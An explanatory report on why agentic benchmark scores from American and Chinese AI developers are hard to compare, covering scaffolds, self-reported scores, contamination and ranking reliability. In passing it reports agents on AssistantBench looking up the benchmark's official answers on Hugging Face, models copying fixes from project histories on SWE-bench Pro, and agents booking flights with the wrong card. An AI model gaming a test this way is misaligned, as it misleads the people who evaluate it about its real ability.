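# Comparing the agentic capability of frontier AI developers without shared public measures

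## What a fair comparison of AI agents would require

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model carries out tasks with many steps by using tools, such as a web browser or command line, and acting on the results. Agentic capability is how well a system does this. Companies in the United States and China sell agents that write software, search the web and operate other programs, and they publish test scores for them. Each company chooses its own tests and runs them in its own way, so two published scores seldom measure the same thing.

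Agents are hard to compare fairly partly because each test can involve many steps. A language model on its own answers a question with text that a tester can mark. An agent opens a file or web page, reads it, chooses its next action, and continues until it finishes, gives up or reaches a limit. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) noted in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that a single attempt often uses hundreds of thousands of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

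To act as an agent, a model needs a scaffold (often called a harness), the software that gives it tools, manages its memory and runs its actions. The tester also sets a token budget, which limits how much text the model may read and write while attempting a task. Any result therefore depends on five elements: the model, scaffold, token budget, task set and scoring rule. A better scaffold can raise a score even when the model is unchanged.

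### Two scores of 70%

Take an invented case. Developers A and B each announce that their agent scores 70% on "coding tasks". They obtained the figures under these conditions:

| Element | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Its largest model, in an internal version without safeguards | The version that customers buy |
| Scaffold | Command line, web search, notes kept between steps | Command line only |
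| Token budget | 2 million tokens per attempt | 200,000 tokens per attempt |
| Task set | 500 known bugs in public Python projects | 100 new features in private code, in four languages |
| Scoring rule | Solved if any of three attempts passes the automatic tests | One attempt, which must pass the tests and a programmer's review |

The number of attempts alone could account for a large difference. Suppose A's agent solves a given task with probability p on each independent attempt. Its chance of at least one success in three attempts is 1 − (1 − p)³. If all the tasks were equally hard, a score of 70% would mean that p is about 33%. If the agent instead solved 70% of the tasks every time and the rest never, its single-attempt rate would also be 70%. So A's single-attempt rate, which is what B reported, is between 33% and 70%, and A's announcement doesn't include enough information to narrow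 that range.

The remaining differences are harder to quantify. A's bugs have published repairs, which the model may have seen in training. B's agent has a tenth of the tokens, cannot look anything up, and must satisfy a human reviewer. B may well have the stronger model, but its tasks could also be easy. Finding out would require running both models under the same conditions, and even then a small gap would be hard to distinguish from chance. With 100 tasks and a true success rate of 70%, the standard error is about 4.6 percentage points.

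Similar problems arise in real tests. Kapoor and colleagues ran 21,730 attempts with nine models on nine benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), at a cost of about $40,000, and varied the scaffold as well as the model. They also ran some models at more than one level of reasoning effort, which controls how much a model works through a problem before answering. More effort lowered accuracy in most runs, so testers cannot assume that raising it will always improve a model's score. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 30% and its smaller o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the cost, so which is the better agent depends on how much the buyer cares about cost.

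### Conditions for a shared measure

A public measure that covered all developers fairly would need:

- the same tasks for every agent
- comparable elicitation and token budgets
- the same scorer
- equal access to the models
- tasks on which no developer has trained.

Elicitation means choosing prompts, tools and settings so that a test shows what a model can do. Testers can disagree about what makes elicitation comparable across models. Running every model in the same scaffold makes the runs uniform, but that scaffold may suit the model its programmers wrote it for. If each developer brings its own scaffold instead, every model performs nearer its best, but the score also reflects how much engineering each developer put in. Kapoor and colleagues found that programmers often write support for particular models directly into their scaffolds, and that a scaffold can fail without warning, which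 makes the model look weaker than it is.

A common scorer has to assess agents' behaviour as well as their answers. AssistantBench, a set of web-assistance tasks, includes an instruction not to guess. Kapoor and colleagues found that some models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, then withheld correct answers they had found and lost marks. Other agents searched for the benchmark itself on Hugging Face, a public site for models and datasets, and copied the official answer. A scorer that checks only the final answer counts this copying as a success.

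Contamination, the presence of test tasks or their answers in a model's training data, is a separate problem from looking up answers during a test. A contaminated model may reproduce a solution from memory, and the record of its actions may look normal. The usual protection is a held-out benchmark, whose tasks the testers keep private so that nobody can train on them. However, outsiders then cannot inspect the tasks for errors. The tasks are also not completely secret if the model runs on its developer's own servers, because the tester has to send them there.

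Developers use many of the same benchmarks, but test conditions and coverage differ. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed earlier work on their nine benchmarks and found only two on which anyone had run four or more of their nine models with the same scaffold. In their own project they used common conditions, but the models were from 2025, and DeepSeek was the only Chinese developer included.

### The developers and access to their models

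Equal access is difficult because developers distribute their models in two ways. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers set during training, and run the model on their own machines. A closed model stays with its developer or a licensed host, and outsiders send it requests over the internet. Most leading Chinese models are open and most top American ones are closed, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*.

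The division is not strict. Google and OpenAI also publish smaller open models, and Alibaba's newest flagship is closed. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 but posted the weights only later that month, according to an interview in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*.

Downloading a model lets a tester control which version is running. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace the model behind an unchanged name without notice, and that services which resell access may run a compressed version whose parameters have lower numerical precision. But few outsiders own machines that can run a model as large as Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, as Shen (2026) reported in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*. At four bits each, those parameters would fill about 1.4 terabytes of memory.

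TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that the three largest American developers and Alibaba released new flagship models within ten days in November 2026. For the other Chinese developers, the table below relies on The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

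| Developer | Country | Leading models in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 (November) |
| OpenAI | United States | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol (November) |
| Google | United States | Gemini 4 Argon (October); Gemini 4 Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon (November) |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen4-Max (November) |
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
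| Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI | China | GLM-5.3 (August) |
| DeepSeek | China | V4 series (first previewed in April) |

The American companies Meta and SpaceXAI also build frontier models. Any such list goes out of date quickly. In July, Kimi K3 was third in the world on the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models. By mid-September it had fallen to ninth, according to The Korea Times, after four American developers released newer models.

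### A product, a model, or everything a developer has

People who ask which developer is ahead may be comparing released products, underlying models, or everything each developer has, including unreleased models. These comparisons can give different answers.

A released product is a model together with its safeguards, tools and price, so two products can differ even when they share a model. Anthropic's two flagships, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, are the same model, TecAdmin reports, but Mythos has fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic restricts it mainly to organisations it has verified. If Fable refuses a hacking task that Mythos completes, the difference comes from Anthropic's safeguards, not from the model's capability.

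OpenAI has proposed a way to compare models before developers turn them into agents. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki argued that developers should share a measure called perplexity, which captures how well a model predicts the next token of a text. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which is the average of −log p over all the tokens in the test text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. On a held-out sample of OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, which began to produce new results in mathematics, scored about 0.76.

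Pachocki conceded that developers' figures are hard to compare because they test on different texts and train on different mixtures of data. The Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* pointed out that developers also split text into tokens differently, and an average per token means something different when the tokens are longer. No other developer's figures were available at the time. A more basic problem for agents is that training a model to reason step by step makes it far more capable without lowering its perplexity. A shared perplexity score would therefore reflect the pretrained model an agent is built on but leave out much of what makes the agent work.

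OpenAI's figures also include a model that outsiders cannot use. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* for METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do. They left out the internal model when they calculated that log-perplexity had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than before. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models in-house for months, while some evidence suggests that Chinese developers rush theirs out. Comparing the two countries by release date would then understate the American lead. The article adds two months to correct for this, but that is its author's personal estimate, and few outsiders can test unreleased models to check it.

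### Why the size of the lead matters

In September 2026 the size of this lead became part of a policy argument. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for developers to improve their models more slowly so that work on safety can keep up (Amodei, 2026). He said that this "pacing" would not mean a halt to training. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, that developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that democratic governments then seek an understanding with authoritarian ones.

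Amodei also said that pacing within democracies would be "limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes", chiefly China's, because a slowdown longer than that lead would let Chinese projects pull ahead. On this reasoning, US companies could slow down for six months if their lead were eight months, but not if it were two. President Trump shared the concern but opposed slowing down because the United States could not risk losing its advantage, as Kumari (2026) reported in *AI slow down*.

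Zilan Qian, a research scholar at GovAI who studies Chinese AI, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and none had a clear answer. Qian argues that fear of losing a race shapes the debate more than measurements do. If so, a better estimate of the lead may change fewer minds than Amodei's formula suggests.

Others dispute the arithmetic. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that America's advantage in computing power, about nine to one, matters more than a research lead of a few months. Parrack estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, enough to do research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability, so it could regain ground it had given up. ChinaTalk's article questions whether China would keep its pace. Chinese developers get part of their speed from distillation (training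 a model on another model's outputs) and from waiting until American methods become cheap to copy. If American developers held back new models for six months, their Chinese rivals would lose about six months of material to learn from.

Both objections suggest that a slowdown would use up less of the lead than Amodei implies, but both depend on rough estimates and assume that American export controls will hold. Amodei's argument still needs a figure for the starting lead, and that figure should cover all the models developers have, including unreleased ones, because an unreleased model can already help its developer build the next one. Most published estimates compare only released models. They range from "weeks", according to analysts Shen cited in July 2026, to nine months, the upper figure Tom's Hardware gave that November.

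## Scores that developers publish about themselves

A developer that releases a model usually publishes a table comparing its scores with those of rival models. The developer picks the benchmarks, the scaffold and the level of reasoning effort. It also decides whether to run the rival models itself, copy the scores that their developers announced, or use an outside leaderboard. Each choice may favour the developer's own model, even when the choice is sensible.

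Developers often copy their rivals' scores from other reports. In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) studied 40 technical reports on open-weight language models, sampled at random from those linked in a popular software library. Developers copied at least some of their rivals' scores in 22 of the reports, and reran the rivals' models under one set-up in only eight. Language models read and coded the reports, and nobody has checked the coding by hand, though the two main coders agreed fairly well on these points. The sample also leaves out models with no linked report, which are the least documented.

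### The results table for Kimi K3

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July 2026 with a long table and detailed notes on how it obtained the figures. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) sets the model beside Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. The table has 35 rows: 12 for agentic tasks, 12 for vision, eight for coding and three for reasoning and knowledge. Kimi K3 scored higher than Opus 4.8 in 30 rows, GPT-5.6 Sol in 19 and Fable 5 in 12, according to a count by the blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

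Moonshot ran its own model at maximum effort and, on most of the coding tests, in its own scaffold, Kimi Code. When it also ran rival models, it generally used their developers' scaffolds, Claude Code for Anthropic's models and Codex for OpenAI's. It took other figures from public leaderboards or the rivals' announcements. Four rows show how much these details can matter. Some of the conditions here come from a longer table that Moonshot published later that month on its *Kimi K3* download page.

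| Benchmark | Kimi K3 | Rival | Difference in conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Marathon (long coding tasks) | 42.0 | Claude Fable 5: 35.0 | Fable 5's safeguards triggered a switch to another model on 35% of tasks |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 88.3 | Claude Fable 5: 84.6, later 88.0 | Kimi K3 ran in Kimi Code, Fable 5 in a scaffold called Terminus 2 |
| BrowseComp (difficult web searches) | 91.2 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 90.4 | Kimi K3 scored 90.4 without a method that condenses its earlier text |
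| Kimi Code Bench 2.0 (Moonshot's own test) | 72.9 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 64.8 | GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10 of the 80 tasks |

Kimi K3's widest lead over Fable 5 was on SWE-Marathon. When Fable 5's safeguards block a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers it, and Moonshot acknowledged that this "fallback" may have lowered Fable 5's score. Using the older model can't be the whole explanation, because Opus 4.8 scored 40.0 on its own, five points more than Fable 5 with the fallback. Switching models in the middle of a task may itself lower the score, or a few tasks may have swung the result. Moonshot also adjusted some tasks to run on Nvidia's H20 chips, so its figures don't come from the official version of the test.

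The gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 on Kimi Code Bench may reflect OpenAI's safeguards more than any difference in capability, because refusals could account for all of it. If the ten refused tasks counted as failures, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about 74 on the other 70, slightly more than Kimi K3 averaged on all 80.

In Moonshot's launch table, Fable 5 had the same Terminal-Bench score as Opus 4.8. Moonshot later raised Fable 5's score to 88.0 without giving a reason, which cut Kimi K3's lead over it from 3.7 points to 0.3. Other revisions favored Kimi K3. Its score rose from 73.2 to 76.5 on Toolathlon-Verified, a test of tool use, and from 37.6 to 41.0 on APEX-Agents, a test of professional work. On both tests it moved from behind GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8 to ahead of them, so its number of wins depends on which version of the table a reader uses.

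Moonshot's choice of scaffold seems to have mattered less. On DeepSWE, a coding test, Kimi K3 scored 67.5 in Kimi Code and 67.3 in a simpler public scaffold. On Kimi Code Bench it did slightly better in Anthropic's scaffold than in Moonshot's.

### What the number of wins can support

A count of wins gives each row the same weight, whatever the margin. Five of Kimi K3's 12 wins over Fable 5 were by less than one point, including a win by a tenth of a point on SpreadsheetBench 2. The 35 rows also cover only 30 tests, because five tests appear twice, with and without tools. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 won 19 rows, lost 14 and tied one, and the remaining row has no score for Sol. If each of the 33 rows with a winner were a coin toss, Kimi K3 would win at least 19 of them about a quarter of the time.

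The choice of subjects is a bigger problem. Vision and agentic tests fill 24 of the 35 rows. scaling01 pointed out that the table had no tests of cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or long context (working with very long texts). It also had little mathematics and didn't show how many tokens each model used. Leaving out a subject can hide a weakness. In early results from Epoch AI, a research institute that tests models independently, Kimi K3 did worse on the difficult mathematics problems of FrontierMath than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old.

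But a missing benchmark doesn't always mean the model scored poorly on it. When Moonshot added a long-context test to its later table, Kimi K3 had the highest score. That table still had no benchmark devoted to cybersecurity, although Moonshot said its in-house coding test includes some cybersecurity tasks.

scaling01 concluded that the launch table could not show that Kimi K3 was better overall than Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but that it did show coding ability comparable to current American models. The coding rows support this. Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on all eight and GPT-5.6 Sol on six, though it beat Fable 5 on only three. Early outside testing by Artificial Analysis largely confirmed Moonshot's results, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

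Despite the count of wins, Moonshot wrote that Kimi K3's overall performance still trailed both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Fortune (2026) reported that Moonshot claimed its model had "substantially outperformed" Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, but in Moonshot's announcement those words describe a single experiment, in which the models tried to speed up GPU kernels, the small programs that run on graphics chips.

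### Self-reported and independent scores

Another organisation can check a developer's score by running the same test on the same model, but this seldom happens. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and found that 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark had scores from only one party. In 181 cases, different organisations had reported the same measure for the same model, and in 94 of these their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold.

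Most published scores also lack the details an outsider would need to repeat the test. Reuel and colleagues looked for basic settings, such as the limit on a model's output, and found at least one missing from 96.5% of results. For agentic benchmarks, they also looked for the evaluation plan and the limits on each run, and never found them. Developers reported fewer of these details than outside testers did where both had reported on the same model and benchmark. However, Reuel and colleagues built much of their database with automatic converters, which may miss settings that a developer gives in a footnote, as Moonshot did.

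In *Close, But How Close?*, Donahue (2026), a fellow of the AI safety research programme SPAR, compared 194 pairs of developer-published and independent scores. The developers' scores were higher by 5.0 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 3.51 to 6.55), and SPAR reports that this difference did not vary significantly between American and Chinese developers (p = 0.29). The same project estimates the gap between the two countries' best models at 1.4% to 6.8%, depending on the index, so a bias of this size could easily distort a comparison that mixes developers' scores with independent ones.

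Each pair consists of a developer's score and an outside tester's score for the same model on the same benchmark. Donahue drew them from Artificial Analysis, Epoch AI and LLM Stats, a website that collects developers' claims. A language model matched the different names that these sources use for models and benchmarks. According to SPAR, the project then graded the pairs:

- "Gold" if the model, the benchmark and the test method all matched
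- "Silver" if one of these was uncertain
- "Bronze" if the methods were explicitly different.

The check on method covers prompting, scoring and tools, but does not explicitly cover the scaffold or the token budget. Where the sources gave no details, a language model judged whether the methods matched. Reuel and colleagues found that sources rarely give these details for agents. SPAR describes the 194 pairs as having passed all three checks but does not make clear whether that excludes every Silver and Bronze pair. The two scores in a pair may therefore come from different scaffolds, and part of the 5.0 points may reflect differences in set-up.

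The study probably also applies more to question-answering than to agents. Only 15 benchmarks had enough scores from both developers and independent evaluators. SPAR's example is GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, on which the developer of MiMo-V2-Flash reported 83.7% and Artificial Analysis measured 83.5%. SPAR calls this 0.2-point difference typical of the average, although the average difference is 25 times as large.

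The average difference of five points is a poor correction for any single score, and subtracting it from every score would make some of them less accurate. If the pairs were independent, the confidence interval implies that the differences had a standard deviation of about 11 points. Many developers' scores must then have been close to the independent figure or below it, while others were far above it.

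The comparison between countries is also weaker than it sounds. With that much variation, and an even split of pairs between the two countries, the test would miss a real three-point difference in average bias about half the time. The project's website gives the p-value as 0.29 on one page and 0.13 on another. Neither is statistically significant, but that doesn't show that American and Chinese developers overstate their scores equally. The project's audit listed 27 problems with its method, including a bias towards reasoning models and arbitrary rules for identifying outliers.

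### Why honest scores can still be too high

A developer's score can be higher than an outside tester's without anyone having cheated. If the tester's generic set-up gets less out of the model than the developer's own set-up does, the independent score may be the less accurate measure of what the model can do. SPAR's term "over-reporting" implies that the independent score is the correct one.

Publishing only the best of several scores can raise the reported result, even if the developer does not intend to mislead. If a developer tries five equally good set-ups whose scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of three points, the best score will on average be about 3.5 points above the mean of the five. With ten set-ups, the difference is about 4.6 points.

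*One prompt is not enough* (2026) documents a similar pattern in embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for use in search. For most of the models, the published scores were above the median score across a range of plausible prompts. The developers may have reported scores from the prompt that worked best during development. Developers of agents have even more settings to choose from.

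Contamination inflates a score no matter who runs the test, so comparing developers' scores with independent ones also cannot reveal it, but tests on private tasks can. For instance, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that DeepSeek V4 performed worse than DeepSeek's own report suggested, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*.

### How two shared coding tests lost their standing

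Developers' tables would be easier to compare if they all included the same valid benchmark. For coding agents, SWE-bench Verified came closest to filling that role. It contains 500 problems from real open-source software projects, and a model solves a problem by changing the code so that a set of automatic tests passes. OpenAI created it in 2024 by having three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems from an earlier benchmark and keeping those without obvious faults.

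In February 2026 OpenAI explained why it had stopped using the benchmark. It had audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and found that at least 82 of them (59.4%) had faulty tests that rejected working solutions. The rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower, because the audit left out the problems that o3 solved consistently. Still, those 82 problems are about 16% of the benchmark's 500.

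OpenAI also found that all the frontier models it tested could reproduce original, human-written fixes, a sign of contamination. Faulty tests lower a model's score and memorised answers raise it, but the two faults can also combine when a test checks for a detail that the task description never mentions. A model that works out its own solution will usually fail such a test, while one that remembers the original fix may pass. Near the top of the scale, a higher score could therefore mean that a model has seen more of the answers.

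OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI. Its public part has 731 tasks in several programming languages. OpenAI reported that the pass rate of frontier models rose from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation after estimating in a second audit that about 30% of the tasks were broken, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

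The second audit was more thorough. AI agents ran the tests, inspected the files and flagged suspect tasks, and five engineers then independently reviewed each flagged task, according to the news site NeuronFeed. The engineers were more likely than the agents to call a task broken. For example, they found that 9.4% of tasks had tests that checked too little, while the agents put the figure at 4.1%.

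Together, the two figures cast doubt on the high scores. If 30% of the tasks were broken, a model that solved every sound task and no others would score 70%. A model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, which might be because the tests were lax or because it knew the expected answer. Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' recorded histories.

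OpenAI competes with other developers ranked on these benchmarks, so it has an interest in which tests the industry uses. But it had built one of the benchmarks it criticised and recommended the other, and the finding by Artificial Analysis gives some independent support to its criticism of SWE-bench Pro.

For *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, ran every model with the same basic scaffold instead of the developers' own. This removes one source of unfairness but does not fix the broken tasks.

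Moonshot's launch table for Kimi K3 includes neither benchmark. Its coding scores come from newer ones, such as DeepSWE, FrontierSWE and SWE-Marathon. These may be better tests, but outsiders have had less time to find their faults, and older models often have no scores on them.

### Internal measures of automated research

Developers have also begun to report how much of their own research their models do. These figures cover real work, often on unreleased systems, but are even harder to compare than benchmark scores.

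Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that its Claude models "lead" under human supervision. Anthropic put this at 26% in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and used its own models to make the ratings. OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

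The index is a share of one company's work, while the intern is a threshold that a system either meets or does not, so neither can be converted into the other. A system could qualify as an intern and still lead very little of its developer's research, perhaps because staff assign it few projects. The index also depends on the kind of work a company does. Suppose writing GPU kernels made up 10% of one developer's research and 30% of another's. If the two developers had identical models that led all the kernel work and nothing else, their scores would be 10% and 30%.

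Both companies also judged their own results. Anthropic used its own models to determine what counts as leading a piece of work, and another company's models might classify the same work differently. To check these results, an outsider would need the internal research records, which would reveal much of what the companies want to keep from competitors.

Moonshot has made a looser claim of this kind. It wrote in its announcement that an early version of Kimi K3 did most of the team's kernel optimisation late in the model's development. The company didn't explain whether "most" referred to hours, kernels or lines of code, and the claim covers only one part of its research.

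Outsiders can at least test kernel optimisation. In Moonshot's own experiment, each model had up to 24 hours in an identical environment to speed up four sets of GPU code, and Kimi K3 performed about as well as Fable 5. Another tester could give every developer's model the same code, chips and time limit. This would compare the models on a task that matters to the companies' research, though it would not show how much of that research each company has automated.

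## Experiments on how much the scaffold changes the result

The scores in a developer's results table depend on both the model's strength and the help it gets from its scaffold. To separate the two, a tester has to run the same model in several scaffolds, and several models in each scaffold. Kapoor and colleagues, led from Princeton University, did both for their Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL).

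For most of its nine benchmarks, the group used a scaffold that earlier researchers had written for that benchmark. CORE-Agent, for example, has prompts for reproducing the results of scientific papers, which is the task in CORE-Bench Hard. The group also wrote a general-purpose scaffold and ran it unchanged on three benchmarks. On Online Mind2Web, where agents carry out tasks on live websites, the group compared two scaffolds for controlling a browser, BrowserUse and SeeAct.

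The specialised scaffolds usually did better than the general-purpose one. CORE-Agent beat it in 9 of 12 comparisons, and the specialised scaffold for SWE-bench Verified Mini, a 50-task version of the coding benchmark, beat it in 11 of 12. Scaffolds don't seem to help every model equally, so the choice of scaffold can change the ranking as well as the scores. On Online Mind2Web, Anthropic's Claude models did better with BrowserUse and OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct, so a tester who used only one scaffold would have unintentionally favoured one company.

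### What the transcripts showed

Kapoor and colleagues also used Docent, a tool that uses language models to find particular behaviours, to search 1,634 transcripts from three benchmarks, and checked a sample of its findings by hand. In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent met an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file. The obstacle did not necessarily cause the failure, since agents often recover from errors.

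Some instructions contradicted each other. AssistantBench required agents to return a blank if they could not find an answer, while the scaffold required them to return something and set a marker to "false". Some models then explained why they were abstaining, and the scorer counted the explanation as a wrong answer.

The most serious fault was in a scaffold from the official repository of τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. The scaffold shows the model worked examples before it starts, and some of those examples were tasks from the test. The group found the leak only after paying for the runs, which it then discarded. The transcripts also showed agents booking flights with the wrong credit card, which is penalized no more than declining to answer.

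### A formula for the reliability of a ranking

In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) later used the leaderboard's data to ask more generally how far a ranking of models would hold up if the tasks or scaffolds changed. The Stanford-led group analysed 30,859 runs on 22 benchmarks, nine from HAL and 13 from the Harbor Index, a collection of difficult agent tasks. About 97% of the runs come from HAL, and the results for individual benchmarks use only HAL's nine.

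They used generalizability theory, a method from educational and psychological testing that splits the variation in scores into separate sources. For a ranking of models on one benchmark, the formula is:

reliability = σ²(model) / [σ²(model) + σ²(model×task)/tasks + σ²(model×scaffold)/scaffolds + residual/(tasks×scaffolds)]

Each σ² is a variance, a measure of how widely something is spread:

- σ²(model) is the spread in ability that persists across tasks and scaffolds.
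- σ²(model×task) is larger when some models are unusually good or bad at particular tasks.
- σ²(model×scaffold) is larger when some models suit particular scaffolds, as Claude models suited BrowserUse.
- The residual is everything else, including chance.

Reliability, which runs from 0 to 1, is the squared correlation between the measured results and the lasting ability the test is meant to capture. A reliability of 0.5 therefore means a correlation of about 0.71. Hardy and colleagues calculate reliability on a log-odds scale, so it only approximately describes a leaderboard of percentages.

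An invented example shows how the terms behave. Let σ²(model) be 1, σ²(model×task) be 2, σ²(model×scaffold) be 0.8 and the residual be 3.2.

| Tasks | Scaffolds | Runs per model | Error terms added to σ²(model) | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 100 | 0.040 + 0.400 + 0.032 | 0.68 |
| 500 | 2 | 1,000 | 0.004 + 0.400 + 0.003 | 0.71 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited | 0 + 0.400 + 0 | 0.71 |
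| 25 | 4 | 100 | 0.080 + 0.200 + 0.032 | 0.76 |
| 50 | 4 | 200 | 0.040 + 0.200 + 0.016 | 0.80 |

With two scaffolds, the model×scaffold term stays at 0.4 however many tasks the tester adds, because each new task uses the same two scaffolds. Adding tasks until there are ten times as many runs raises reliability only from 0.68 to 0.71. Spreading the original 100 runs over four scaffolds, with half as many tasks, raises it to 0.76.

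The formula has no term for a scaffold's general quality, because a scaffold that helps all models equally doesn't change their ranking. Leaving it out is valid only if every model runs in the same scaffolds. When a developer's table reports each model in a different scaffold, differences in scaffold quality add error, and the ranking is less reliable than the formula implies.

### How reliable current rankings are

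HAL's benchmarks rank combinations of model and scaffold more reliably than they rank the underlying models. Hardy and colleagues estimated reliabilities of 0.935 to 0.994 for rankings of the fixed combinations, and 0.148 to 0.841 for rankings of the models. Scores that reliably compare products can therefore be poor evidence about the models inside them.

The group also calculated how similar the models' rankings were under two scaffolds on the same tasks. Agreement was lowest on Online Mind2Web, at 0.151, and highest on CORE-Bench Hard, at 0.852. The 95% intervals are wide but do not overlap, running from 0.004 to 0.577 for Online Mind2Web and from 0.631 to 0.947 for CORE-Bench Hard. The scaffold could also change which tasks an agent solved without changing its overall score much.

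Adding unlimited tasks would raise the reliability of a benchmark's model ranking by at most 0.097. Only CORE-Bench Hard and SciCode, a test of scientific programming, could pass 0.75 this way. Online Mind2Web already has 300 tasks, and an infinite number would raise its reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153.

Using several benchmarks helps more. A model can be unusually good at one benchmark, just as it can suit one scaffold, and this advantage averages out across benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues projected that moving from one benchmark to all nine, with the same total number of tasks, would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. Running all nine in full costs more than $47,000. Running about 14 tasks from each would cost $8,144, or 83% less, and still give a reliability of about 0.71.

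The pooled analysis's ranking of the models agreed better with results on four benchmarks left out of the estimates than a simple average of HAL scores did (a mean rank correlation of 0.789 against 0.463). Each comparison had only six to 20 models, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

A larger weakness is that most benchmarks had only two scaffolds and none had more than three, which is very little data for estimating how much scaffolds vary. The scaffolds were also not a random sample. Each benchmark generally paired a general-purpose scaffold with one built for that benchmark, and two mature commercial coding scaffolds may differ less than such a pair.

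Reliability also depends on which models a tester compares. If the models are close in ability, σ²(model) is small and the ranking is unreliable even on a good benchmark. Hardy and colleagues treat this as a limit on using their figures to judge benchmark quality, but it also affects anyone comparing the leading developers, whose models are close in ability.

Other work suggests that the choice of model matters more than the scaffold in many cases. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) cites Exgentic, a comparison of five agent designs and five models on six benchmarks. Among closed models, the choice of model explained more of the variation in overall performance than the agent design did. These results are compatible with the Stanford-led study, because the scaffold can decide the order of models that are all near the top even if its effect is smaller than the differences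 between weak and strong models.

### The GAIA experiment

HAL's scaffolds came from many different projects. Starace (2026) made a more controlled comparison in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, running five models in the same three scaffolds. He registered his predictions before collecting data. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. GAIA's questions require an assistant to search the web, read files and reason in several steps. Starace used 53 questions from the easiest level and 86 from the next, with three attempts at each question.

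The scaffolds organised the work differently:

- ReAct alternates between reasoning and acting in a single loop.
- Planner-Actor-Rater gives the model three roles: one plans the work, one carries it out and one reviews progress.
- Planner-then-executor has the model write a full plan without tools, then follow it with tools.

Starace predicted that the choice of scaffold would change at least one model's score on the easier questions by at least 10 percentage points, and Haiku's score differed by 23 points. He also predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold, perhaps because they could organise their own work, but this prediction failed on the harder questions. Opus, the most capable Anthropic model, had the largest gap in the experiment at 28 points, scoring 56% in ReAct and 84% in Planner-Actor-Rater.

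The 28-point gap leaves out attempts that failed because of a fault in the connection to Anthropic's service. Counting them as wrong answers reduces the gap to 14 points. The fault involved fetching web pages, so the excluded attempts may have been on harder or more web-dependent questions. The scaffolds also had different tools. ReAct controlled a web browser, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor. In Starace's statistical model, those two scaffolds had nearly equal advantages over ReAct for Opus, so the tools may account for much of the gap. The gap is still a scaffold effect, since tools are part of a scaffold, but it is weak evidence that dividing the work into roles helped.

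The prediction was partly right. On the easier questions, after Starace excluded the same faulty attempts, the gap shrank from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and three for Opus. Stronger models may need less help with easy work but still benefit from it on hard work.

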